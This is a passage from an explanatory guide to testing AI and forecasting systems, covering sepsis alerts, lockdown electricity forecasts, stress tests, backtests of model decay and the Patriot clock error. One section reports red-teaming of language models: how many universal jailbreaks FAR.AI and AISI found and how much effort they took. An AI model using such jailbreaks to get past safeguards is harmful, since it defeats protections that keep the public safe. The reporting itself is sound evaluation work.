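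Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the records by the week of the first COVID-19 case, used one alert threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so about 9 percent of patients triggered one. Three weeks after it, they had fewer patients (6,634) but more alerts (1,363 a day), and the share rose to 21 percent.

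Part of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. But even if the missing patients had been there and none had triggered an alert, the rate would have been only 14 percent (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the increase came from about 410 additional alerts a day.

These counts don't show whether the model became less accurate. Measuring accuracy requires comparing its predictions with who developed sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for 38,455 hospitalisations in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Many of the additional alerts in 2020 may have been correct, since more than a quarter of COVID-19 inpatients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Correct alerts can still overwhelm nurses, and Wong and colleagues point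 out that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts with bacterial sepsis in mind, so it may not suit COVID-19.

### Electricity forecasts during lockdown

Power companies must forecast demand accurately because they can store little electricity. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied the type of model the French provider EDF mainly uses, which predicts demand from the weather, the calendar and recent demand. They trained it on data up to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39 percent from September to mid-March and 4.83 percent in the first month of lockdown, when it kept predicting too much demand.

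In California, electrical load forecasts were 1.28 percent too high in April 2019 and 5.39 percent too high a year later, according to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). German forecasts went from 3.51 percent too low to 2.49 percent too high. Measuring only the size of the German error would have shown an improvement and missed the shift of six percentage points.

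Nobody could have known in 2019 that France would lock down in March 2020, but forecasters already had data on French electricity demand when many businesses are closed, as they are every Saturday. Weekdays during lockdown came to resemble Saturdays. Italy had also locked down about a week earlier, which gave forecasters evidence of how people respond to a stay-at-home order. Obst and colleagues tried using both kinds of knowledge, along with a Kalman filter, a standard technique that adjusts a model a little after each new observation.

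| Forecasting method | Average error, 16 March to 15 April | Average error, 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Corrected with Italian data | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Kalman filter | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter told when lockdown began | 2.73% | 1.62% |

Forecasts that treated every day as a Saturday were worse than the unchanged model's, but they tended to be too low, while the unchanged model's were too high. A planner with both would have had a rough range for demand during a lockdown. Adding the Saturday forecast to a weighted mixture of the other methods cut the mixture's error in the first month from 3.01 to 2.54 percent.

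Obst and colleagues chose the Saturday scenario after seeing lockdown data. They also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which makes every method look more accurate than it would be in real use. Their results show that useful information existed before the lockdown, but not that a tester in 2019 would have thought to use it.

### How to run a stress test

A stress test puts a system under increasingly extreme conditions to find out where it stops meeting its requirements. Testers first choose variables that could change suddenly, such as the number of patients, how ill they are or how many measurements are missing. Suppose the testers of a sepsis model choose the share of patients who are severely ill. Each day, the model alerts staff to 5 percent of ordinary patients and 45 percent of severely ill ones. The hospital has 400 patients, and its nurses can answer 60 alerts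 a day.

The testers then move the variable to the worst value in the hospital's records and beyond. They can do this without inventing patients, by drawing more of the severely ill ones from old records. If s is the share of patients who are severely ill and N the number of patients, the expected number of alerts a day is

N · [0.45 · s + 0.05 · (1 − s)]

| Severely ill | Alerts a day with 400 patients | Alerts a day with 260 patients |
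|---|---|---|
| 10% (normal) | 36 | 23 |
| 20% (worst on record) | 52 | 34 |
| 40% | 84 | 55 |
| 60% | 116 | 75 |

With 400 patients, the nurses can cope with the worst week on record, but they reach their limit when 25 percent of patients are severely ill. Testing only up to the worst recorded week would not have shown how close that limit was. The testers should also vary the alert rates, because a new disease may not resemble the old cases. If the model alerted staff to 70 percent of severely ill patients instead of 45 percent, the nurses would reach their limit when about 15 percent of patients were severely ill.

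At each setting, the testers record the error rate and workload, and check whether the system gives any sign of trouble. Forecasts often come with a range that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Operators will trust the forecasts too much if that range stays narrow while the forecasts get worse. If EDF had based such a range on its model's errors before lockdown, the range would have extended about 2,100 megawatts either side of the forecast. Assuming the errors followed a bell curve, it would have contained only about half of the true values in the first month of lockdown.

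Some systems hand uncertain cases to a person. Testers should count how many of its wrong answers the system hands over and how many cases the person receives. If the triage assistant normally refers 2 percent of patients to a senior doctor but refers 40 percent during the stress test, the doctor will become the bottleneck. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the 24-hospital study, similarly warns in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

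The test should also include the end of the shock. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes a model that forecasts electricity demand a year ahead. When researchers ran it on data from spring 2020, it projected the low demand of lockdown forward, and its forecasts were too low for much of the following year. A tester can look for this problem by returning the inputs to normal and measuring how long the system takes to recover.

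### If the next crisis is different

People tend to base scenarios on the last crisis. A hospital that based its scenario on spring 2020 would assume that a third of its beds were empty, as in the right-hand column of the table above. It would conclude that its nurses could cope until 45 percent of patients were severely ill. In an outbreak that left the beds full, the nurses would reach their limit at 25 percent.

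The Italian data caused the same problem within a single crisis. In the first two days of the French lockdown, correcting the forecasts with those data reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the corrected forecasts had about twice the error of the unchanged model.

This is a good reason not to trust any single scenario, but organisations can test how they respond to a failure without knowing what will cause it. For example, the hospital can rehearse the return to paper triage by feeding scrambled proposals into a training exercise and timing how long staff take to switch the assistant off. Wong and colleagues think any health system that uses AI alerts has a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly.

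The Kalman filter can also be used whatever the cause of a shock. It reduced the error in both periods without information about the pandemic, though it did better when the researchers supplied the date lockdown began. To test a system like this, engineers can abruptly lower demand by 10 percent in old data and count the days until the forecasts are accurate again.

The filter works because true demand is known almost immediately. A lender may wait months to learn which borrowers default, so its model can't correct itself as quickly, and the lender needs a fallback such as approving fewer loans. Rehearsals also don't help with failures that nobody notices, so they must be combined with monitoring that can detect a shock in progress.

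### Why attackers change the failure rate

Ordinary users run into a hidden defect at a steady rate because they aren't looking for it. But when people who want the system to fail find an input that triggers the defect, they use it again and tell others.

Suppose a bank's model misses 2 percent of fraudulent payments in a test on last year's cases. Criminals try various payments, see which go through, and discover a type that the model never flags. If 30 percent of fraud attempts next month are of that type, the model will miss

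0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 100 = 31.4 percent

of them. Neither the model nor the behaviour of honest customers has changed. If the criminals sell what they have learned, the figure will go on rising until the bank closes the gap.

The bank's successes also make its test data less useful. Criminals drop the methods the model blocks and put more effort into the others. Testing a new model on last year's cases therefore measures how well it would have done against people who were trying to get past the old one.

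Language models that refuse dangerous requests can fail in a similar way. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer wants it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of such requests, so finding one can make the model comply with many requests it would otherwise have refused.

The chance that an attempt succeeds also depends on the attacker's skill. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested four leading models with combinations of publicly documented techniques, according to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). On xAI's Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 attacks assembled with expert guidance produced 385, about twelve times as many per attempt.

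### Attacker effort as a measure

Testers have no fixed failure rate to report, so they can instead report how much effort it took to defeat the system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this in hours of expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. They have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested.

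Developers defend some areas much better than others, so these figures don't mean that all safeguards have become 40 times stronger. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's team of attackers, gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. The amount of work the developer puts into the model's defences matters more.

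In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, released in July, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's documentation by the security firm Penligent.

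OpenAI had also run an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company fixes the jailbreaks it learns of and tests again, so the ones AISI found may no longer work. But AISI succeeded in every round, which is a reason not to treat a large automated search as a substitute for a few skilled people.

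By contrast, FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of these models, or in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two results for Sol are compatible because FAR.AI tested the released model with known techniques, while AISI's experts worked on pre-launch versions and had extensive inside information. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, let it read the safety monitors' reasoning and switched off some protections so AISI could examine others separately. Outsiders without that access would probably need longer than AISI's experts to find a universal jailbreak.

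FAR.AI concludes that a universal jailbreak for Sol or Fable 5 costs more than $14,200, but an unsuccessful search supports a weaker claim. If the search cost $14,200 and each dollar had the same chance of success, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence only that the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak is above about $4,700, a third of the amount spent. This bound applies only to FAR.AI's search method, and a better technique could be much cheaper.

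Developers often report instead how many known attacks a model resists. OpenAI reports that on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 percent. But an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 26 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, and 5 to get past Sol's. That is an improvement, but 26 attempts is not many. After release, other safeguards may stop the attacker sooner, so a test of the whole system should count failed attempts that lead to a blocked account.

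### How much effort is enough

A figure for attackers' effort is meaningful only if the report also says who the attackers were, what they knew, what they were trying to obtain and when they tried. Someone can later check or overturn a result like "Two experts with inside access found no universal jailbreak for biological requests in 40 hours in May", but not a general claim like "The model is secure against jailbreaks".

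Only the first attacker has to find a jailbreak, because others can copy it. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and a thousand people use it, the search took about 25 seconds per user. A draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, therefore scores how easy a jailbreak is to find separately from how easy it is to use. It also scores how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do and how many kinds of attack it works for, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum advises against relying on the system until the consultation on it is finished.

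Whether seven hours is enough depends on what attackers stand to gain, and the potential gain from cyberattacks has risen quickly. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The result shows what an attacker might gain by defeating the safeguards, but not how difficult that would be. Better models may also help attackers find jailbreaks, so last year's measurements of the effort required could be too high today.

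Independent testers can keep these figures up to date only if developers cooperate. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. AISI's December results show that it still tested at least one later OpenAI model without safeguards, but they don't include a new figure for how long its experts need to defeat safeguards.

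## Forecasting gradual decay by testing on later data

Testers can estimate the pace of gradual decay with a backtest, since there is no single event to simulate. They train or freeze a model at a past date and score it on data from later dates, as if it had been in service. If a hospital runs backtests starting in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the models all lose accuracy at about the same pace, the model it builds today will probably do the same.

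### How to run a backtest

Suppose the hospital has five years of triage records, each with the priority that the patient turned out to need. The test has four steps:

1. Pick a past date, t0. Train the model on the year of records before it, then freeze it.
2. Measure the model's error on other records from around t0.
3. Measure the error of the same frozen model on records from a later date, t0 + dT. The gap dT is the model's age.
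4. Repeat this for many start dates and ages, and plot error against age.

Nothing dated after t0 may reach the model before the test. Later information can easily slip in, for example when engineers choose the model's settings using all five years of data, or when a clerk adds the final diagnosis to a record a week after the visit.

Many testers instead shuffle all their records and set aside a random fifth for the test, which hides decay. If a test patient is from March 2024, the training data include other patients from that month and some from 2025. If wound infections became more urgent that winter, the model has already learned this from the other infected patients. The test therefore shows how the model performs when it is almost new, however far back the records go.

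Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, warn that benchmarks may give inflated scores if their training and test data come from the same period. In one of their experiments, GPT-2, an early language model, learned to tell from a tweet whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat. After training on tweets from 2015, it scored 91.4 out of 100 on other tweets from 2015, but only 48.4 on tweets from 2020. (The score, called F1, combines missed cases and false alarms.)

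The old model's age explains only part of that 43-point drop. A model trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on other tweets from 2020, so the later tweets were apparently harder to classify. The old model had lost 29.6 points relative to this fresh one. Testers should therefore also train a fresh model for each later date. If the fresh model does as badly as the old one, the task has become harder and retraining won't help.

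The recorded answers also have to mean the same thing throughout the data. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from Massachusetts General Hospital, describes US hospital claims for dementia from 2016 to 2018. Patients' diagnosis codes often changed over successive hospital stays from a specific disease, such as Alzheimer's, to "unspecified dementia". A model that correctly predicted Alzheimer's would appear to have got worse when tested against the later codes.

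### Simulated deployments of 128 models

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran backtests on 32 datasets: two on temperature and humidity in Basel, four on patients' delays at outpatient clinics, 15 on departure delays at US airports, and 11 on share prices. They applied four standard types of model to each dataset: ridge regression (a linear formula), a random forest (the average of many decision trees), XGBoost (a series of trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and a neural network. This made 128 pairs of model and dataset.

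They simulated 20,000 deployments, though the paper doesn't make clear whether this is the total or the number for each pair. In each one, they picked t0 and dT at random, trained the model on the year before t0, and calculated

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new. Because the errors are squared, a ratio of 2 means the typical error has grown by about 41 percent.

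For each pair, Vela and colleagues plotted the ratios against age and drew curves through the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They found degradation in 91 percent of the pairs, counting both slow declines and collapses.

A simple forecast would have failed on some of the curves. On weather data, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its errors rose steeply, so a tester who followed it for the first ten months would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers found no particular change in the data that explained the timing, and ridge regression stayed accurate with the same training and test data.

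For other pairs, the median error stayed fairly low while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened. The typical deployment still did fine, but the performance of any particular one became much harder to predict. In some cases, the error rose and fell over a year, even for airports and clinics whose data had no visible seasonal pattern, so a model can look better at 12 months than at six.

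A frozen model's expected error can't change unless the data do, so when such a model ages, something in the data must have changed, even if nobody could see it in a plot. Vela and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that ageing is separate from drift, and that drift may trigger ageing but can't fully explain it.

The experiment does show that a change can ruin one model's predictions without harming another's. A random forest, for example, averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest one it was trained on, whereas a linear formula can. Testers therefore have to backtest the model they intend to deploy, since results for a different type of model on the same data may not show how theirs will perform.

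The 91 percent figure describes small models that predict a number, not AI in general. Vela and colleagues kept only pairs that fitted well at the start, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variation in the outcome. This may have raised the figure, because a model that starts badly has less accuracy to lose. But they also left out datasets with abrupt changes, and including them would probably have made the results worse. Because 26 of the 32 datasets describe airports or shares, the 128 pairs provide much less evidence than 128 independent tests would.

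### A single score for the rate of decay

Luu and colleagues reduced the results of a backtest to one number, the temporal degradation (TD) score. Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on data from period t′ and tested on data from period t. They first compare it with a model trained on data from the test period itself:

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] · sign(t′ − t)

If the model's training data are older than the test data, D is its score minus the fresh model's score, which is normally negative. If the training data are newer, the sign function reverses the difference, so D is normally positive. The values of D for one test period then lie around a single rising line. The TD score is the average slope of these lines across test periods, and gives the points lost for each year between training and test. Keeping the test period fixed while varying the training period prevents harder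 test years from being mistaken for ageing.

The researchers calculated the score for eight tasks, using versions of GPT-2. These are five of the results:

| Task | F1 points lost per year |
|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Type of name in a tweet (person, organisation or place) | 0.96 |
| Type of scientific term in an abstract | 0.67 |
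| Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.26 |

The party classifier may have deteriorated so fast partly because the balance between the parties changed. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and by 2020 the reverse was true. The language people use to praise or condemn a restaurant apparently changes much more slowly.

The TD score includes results from models tested on data older than their training data, and these results seldom matter to an operator. In the party task, a model trained on 2020 tweets scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, while one trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on them. Performance therefore fell by 9.1 points a year going backwards in time, compared with 5.9 going forwards. On these figures, the TD score of 7.72 overstates how fast the classifier's performance would have declined after release.

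Updating the underlying language model did little to prevent the loss. When Luu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before training it on the task with labelled tweets from 2015, its score on 2020 tweets rose only from 48.4 to 50.8. The model that learned the task from 2020 labels scored 78.0. An operator who plans to slow decay by switching to a newer base model therefore has reason to backtest that plan too, because the old labels may be the main problem.

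*Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (Nylund, Gururangan and Smith, 2023) reports similar tests with three sizes of another language model, T5. Performance fell roughly linearly from year to year. After adjusting for differences between test years, a straight line explained 91 to 95 percent of the variation for the party classifier, but only 51 to 61 percent for a model that guessed which of two AI conferences had published a paper.

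Over shorter periods, the season can also affect a model's performance. Nylund and colleagues trained 58 models, each on a single month of news between 2012 and 2016, and tested every model on every month. The models did slightly better on the same calendar month in other years. This gain was only about a seventh of the advantage from training on the exact month, but it can still distort a short backtest. If a tester trains a model on data from June and tests it on data from December, part of the loss may come from the season. Training on whole years helps reduce this effect. Vela and colleagues found that the error of a neural network trained on three months of weather varied more with the season than that of one trained on a full year.

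### How a language model's knowledge ages

Retraining a large language model for a hundred past dates would be far too expensive, so testers usually take one finished model and sort the questions by date. They count the model's age from its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

A model's knowledge cutoff can be hard to establish. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's own answer is April 2024. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing models' knowledge, finds two boundaries for the same model, in February 2023 and December 2024. A model's knowledge may decrease gradually over the last months it covers, in which case no single date is right.

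Testers also can't simply tell a current model to answer as if it were 2023. In finance, a model trained on text about the following year's share prices will appear to forecast them very well. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on 2,226 facts and found that their knowledge differed from their reports of it, so a model's own account can't establish which answers it has already seen. The study also included models trained only on text from before fixed dates, which come closer to allowing a proper backtest.

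Comparing results from before and after the cutoff can be misleading too. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions from a forecasting website, such as what a president's approval rating would be on a certain day. GPT-4o answered 62 percent correctly on questions from before its release and 39 percent on questions from July and August 2024, after its release. But the answers to many of the earlier questions could have been in its training data, so it could recall them instead of predicting. Results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 suggest that this matters a great deal. Its accuracy was 60 percent before release, 39 percent in the first period afterwards and 36 percent about a year later, so nearly all of the loss came as soon as it had to predict.

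Zhu and colleagues also measured how well models predicted the words of newly published texts. Performance got worse on BBC news but stayed about the same on Wikipedia. The researchers had GPT-4o classify a sample of the texts, and it labelled 98 percent of the Wikipedia texts as historical and 92 percent of the BBC texts as recent. A newly published article on the history of India, for example, may consist almost entirely of old information. A backtest therefore needs test items with new content, which a recent publication date doesn't guarantee.

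For *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) generated 31,510 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024. The average accuracy of the models they tested fell from 64.7 to 50.7 percent on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50. Refusals counted as wrong answers, which pulled some models well below 50 percent. Dai and colleagues criticise Zhu's test because its 2,769 questions were spread unevenly over time. But they had no freshly trained model of the same kind for comparison, so they can't tell how much of the decline in their own test came from the questions getting harder.

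Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between two versions of a medical guideline. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time and the superseded one 15.1 percent. Models were less accurate on newer guidelines, and the decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because older guidelines have had more time to be cited, so they appear more often in training data. If so, a model's knowledge of recent medicine is already weak at release.

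Other kinds of knowledge end abruptly. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could tell genuine citations from invented ones. The share of genuine papers that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly flagged rose by 35 to 62 percentage points when the papers dated from 2024 and 2025. A doctor's new recommendation often follows from evidence published years earlier, but nobody can know a paper's title before someone has written it. The same model's performance can therefore decline gradually on one task and suddenly on another.

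### Whether search removes the effect

Many language models can now search the web or a collection of documents before answering, which should make the age of their training data matter less. Searching often helps, but how much depends on the documents and on how the model uses them.

The largest gains from giving models outside sources are in law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) used 115 questions about law that changed after the models' cutoffs. Without search, ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 0.18 and 0.21 out of 1 for legal reasoning and for applying the right version of the law. Across the study's two models and four measures, scores were 0.25 to 0.67 with web search and 0.78 to 0.88 with a curated collection of statutes, though someone had already done part of the work by assembling the right statutes.

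In medicine, Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two sets of research tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7 to 85.3 percent, and the other lowered it to 76.6 percent. (The 79.7 percent figure is higher than 70.7 percent apparently because it leaves out invalid answers and "I don't know".) In one failure they examined closely, the model had found the right guideline, but also other pages that may have conflicted with it.

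*TEMPO* (2026) found that a model can do worse with poor search than with no search. Llama-3-70B, an older model, scored 77.3 out of 100 on time-dependent questions without any documents, and lower with every real search method tested. It scored 80.5 when the researchers gave it the right documents.

If a system uses search, the age of its document collection matters as well as the age of the model. When Dai and colleagues let models read news articles only up to a certain date, accuracy dropped noticeably on questions from just after that date. A model with a two-year-old collection of statutes may give confident answers based on laws that have since been repealed. In a backtest, testers have to freeze the collection as well as the model. If the model can search today's web, it may find the answer to a question from last March in pages written in April.

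Accuracy may still decline somewhat even with perfect search. When Dai and colleagues gave models the article containing the answer, accuracy came close to 90 percent but still fell over time for most of them. The researchers attribute the decline to the models' outdated grasp of language, though it could also have happened because later questions were harder.

A simple way to separate these explanations is to add questions whose answers haven't changed. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) does this in a study of why models with search fail to use the evidence available to them. It tests models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026 and on control facts that stayed the same. If a model does badly on both kinds, the age of its knowledge is probably not the main problem.

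### Calculating a shelf life

Operators can use a backtest to decide how long to trust a model before they test or retrain it again. If the error rises in a straight line,

shelf life = tolerated rise in error / rise per month

If an operator can tolerate a 10 percent rise in error, and the median error in the backtest rises by 1 percent a month, the shelf life is ten months. But half of the simulated deployments will have passed the limit by then. If the 75th percentile rises by 3 percent a month, a quarter of them will pass it within 3.3 months. An operator who wants at least a three-in-four chance of staying within the limit should therefore plan the next test for about three months after release. If the increases compound, the two figures fall only slightly, to 9.6 and 3.2 months.

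The choice of percentile depends on how much worse it is to retest too late than too early. The median may be good enough for a model that recommends films. A hospital might prefer the 90th percentile, but it would need many more start dates to estimate that reliably.

If the curves aren't straight, the operator can count simulated deployments instead of using the formula. Vela and colleagues calculated the share of simulated deployments whose error ratio was still below 2 at each age. An operator can do the same with a limit of 1.1 and find the age at which the share falls below 75 percent. This also works when the error jumps suddenly after a year of low error, provided the backtest covers the age at which the jump occurs.

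Small test sets make the shelf life look shorter than it is. The triage assistant, for example, gives 6 in 100 patients the wrong priority. If each measurement uses 1,000 patients, chance alone will make the ratio of two measurements exceed 1.12 about a quarter of the time. The 75th percentile would then be over the 10 percent limit on the first day. The tester can spot this by checking the curve at age zero, where the spread measures the noise.

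The assistant's error rate in the earlier example rose from 6 to 11 percent in two years. If it rose steadily, it passed the limit of a 10 percent relative increase, or an error rate of 6.6 percent, after just under three months. The hospital would need about 26,000 graded patients at each age to distinguish 6.6 from 6 percent directly, according to the sample-size formula for testing changes, but only about 480 to distinguish 11 from 6 percent. A small hospital may therefore have to measure the error rate after two years and estimate when it passed the limit, which is accurate only if the rate rose steadily.

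### When past decay is a guide to future decay

Forecasting from the past pace of decay makes most sense when the cause of the decay is likely to continue, as when a town's population ages a little each year or legislators replace some tax rules in every session. The forecast is more reliable if models from different start dates decayed at similar rates. It is less reliable if one bad winter accounts for most of the rise in error, or if the forecast extends to model ages beyond those in the backtest.

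Extrapolating from earlier results can underestimate later decay, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the test by Dai and colleagues, the model's accuracy on true-or-false questions was 81.2, 79.9, 78.1 and 74.4 percent for the years 2020 to 2023. A straight line through those figures predicts about 73 percent for 2024, but the actual figure was 64.3 percent. The model's training data ended in April 2024, so for most of that year the questions were about events after the cutoff. The earlier figures came from a period the training data covered, and they were a poor guide to accuracy on later events.

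The pace of decline can also change more gradually. For Llama-3-8B, the fitted decline on multiple-choice questions was about 0.06 percent a month around its cutoff in March 2023 and about 0.13 percent a month by the end of that year. A shelf life calculated from the first rate would have been about twice as long as one calculated from the second.

A short history can't show how models would age in a different period, however many deployments are simulated from it. Suppose a company has three years of records, uses a year to train each model and wants to test ages of up to 12 months. All its start dates must fall within a single year. It can simulate 20,000 deployments, but they will all cover the same few seasons and events. If a competitor closed during that time, that one event will affect thousands of simulations, and the percentile curves will still look smooth and precise. Vela and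 colleagues reduced this problem by using datasets that covered several years and testing ages only up to half of each dataset's length.

A regime change, such as a lockdown or a new law, can make a backtest understate or overstate future decay. The French electricity model described earlier had an average error of about 1.4 percent in the six months before lockdown, so a backtest ending in February 2020 would not have predicted the 4.8 percent error that followed. A backtest that includes the lockdown may make ordinary decay look faster than it is. Testers can report the curve with and without such a period, and use a stress test to address the risk of another shock. If they know when a change is coming, such as a new treatment guideline, they should schedule a test for that date regardless of the model's estimated shelf life.

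Testers can also check their forecasting method against past data. The hospital could calculate a shelf life using only records up to the end of 2023, then see how long a model trained at that point would have stayed within the limit. If the forecast was ten months and the model lasted four, testers would have little reason to trust a new forecast of ten months. With only a few years of data, they can repeat this check only a few times, but it may still expose a method that is badly wrong.

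### Input drift and lost accuracy

Backtests need the right answers for later data, which can be expensive or slow to obtain. Measuring how much the inputs have changed avoids this need, but it can be a poor indicator of how much accuracy the model has lost.

The shift toward older triage patients raised the assistant's error rate only because the assistant was less accurate for them. If it had been equally accurate for both age groups, the same change in inputs would not have raised the error rate. A measure of input drift could also have missed the resistant wound infections.

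The results of Vela and colleagues are a strong argument against relying on a measure based on the inputs alone. Their neural network and their ridge regression received the same weather data, so any such measure would have given the same value for both, but only one of them failed. Vela and colleagues also found a model of patient traffic whose error hardly changed for several years, despite outliers and a downward trend in the data.

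How quickly accuracy falls depends on the task as well as the model. In the tests by Luu and colleagues, the party classifier and the model that sorted names both worked on tweets, but the party classifier lost accuracy eight times as fast. Tweets change quickly enough that in *TimeLMs* (2022), a language model trained on tweets up to early 2020 was up to 13.7 percent worse at predicting the words of tweets from late 2021. These changes may hurt the party classifier more because it may rely on topics to identify a politician's party, whereas a person's name still looks like a name when the topics around it change.

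Input drift is some evidence of decay. In Luu and colleagues' data, restaurant reviews had a fairly stable vocabulary, and the performance of the model that rated them declined the slowest. Testers can also redo the earlier calculation by age group with the new mix of patients, but they have to grade a sample of recent cases to find out whether the right answers have changed too.

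## Testing for failures that grow with use

Backtests of a frozen model can't show how the deployed system itself changes with use.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office investigation, the battery had been running for over 100 hours, and its software had a timing error that grew the longer it ran.

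The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part, and its 24-bit registers couldn't hold the result exactly. The error after 100 hours was 0.3433 seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds for each of the 3.6 million tenths counted.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the radar's search area (metres) |
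|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army designed the Patriot missile system to run for only a few hours at one location. After about 20 hours, its radar was searching in the wrong place. A one-hour test that checked only whether the system could track a missile would not have revealed the problem. A test that measured how far the search area had shifted could have revealed it, because the shift grew at a constant rate from the start.

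Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot's search area had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. The system loses its target at 50 percent, so the data implied a limit of about 20 hours, but GAO found that Army officials never worked this out. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Until then, operators could have kept the error small by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

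### What can wear out when the weights are fixed

In the Patriot, only the number in the clock changed with use. An AI system has more parts that do, and each needs its own unit of age and its own kind of reset.

| What ages | Unit of age | What restores it | Cost of the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | Requests or running hours | A restart | A short interruption |
| A conversation | Turns | A new conversation | The user has to explain things again |
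| Stored memory | Sessions or notes | Clearing it or restoring a backup | Useful facts disappear too |
| An agent's own work | Steps | Going back to a checked version | Somebody has to redo the later work |
| A chip | Hours under load | A new chip | Money |

The most familiar problem in the surrounding software is a memory leak, in which a program reserves memory for each request and never releases some of it. If the triage assistant's software leaks 2 megabytes per request on a server with 16,000 megabytes free, it will crash after 8,000 requests. A test with 500 requests would end without a failure, but an engineer who recorded memory use would see that it had risen by 1,000 megabytes and could calculate when the software would crash.

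Leaks and clock errors are easy to test for because they grow steadily and a program can measure them. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure the quality of an agent's notes or of the code it wrote last week.

### Why short tests mislead

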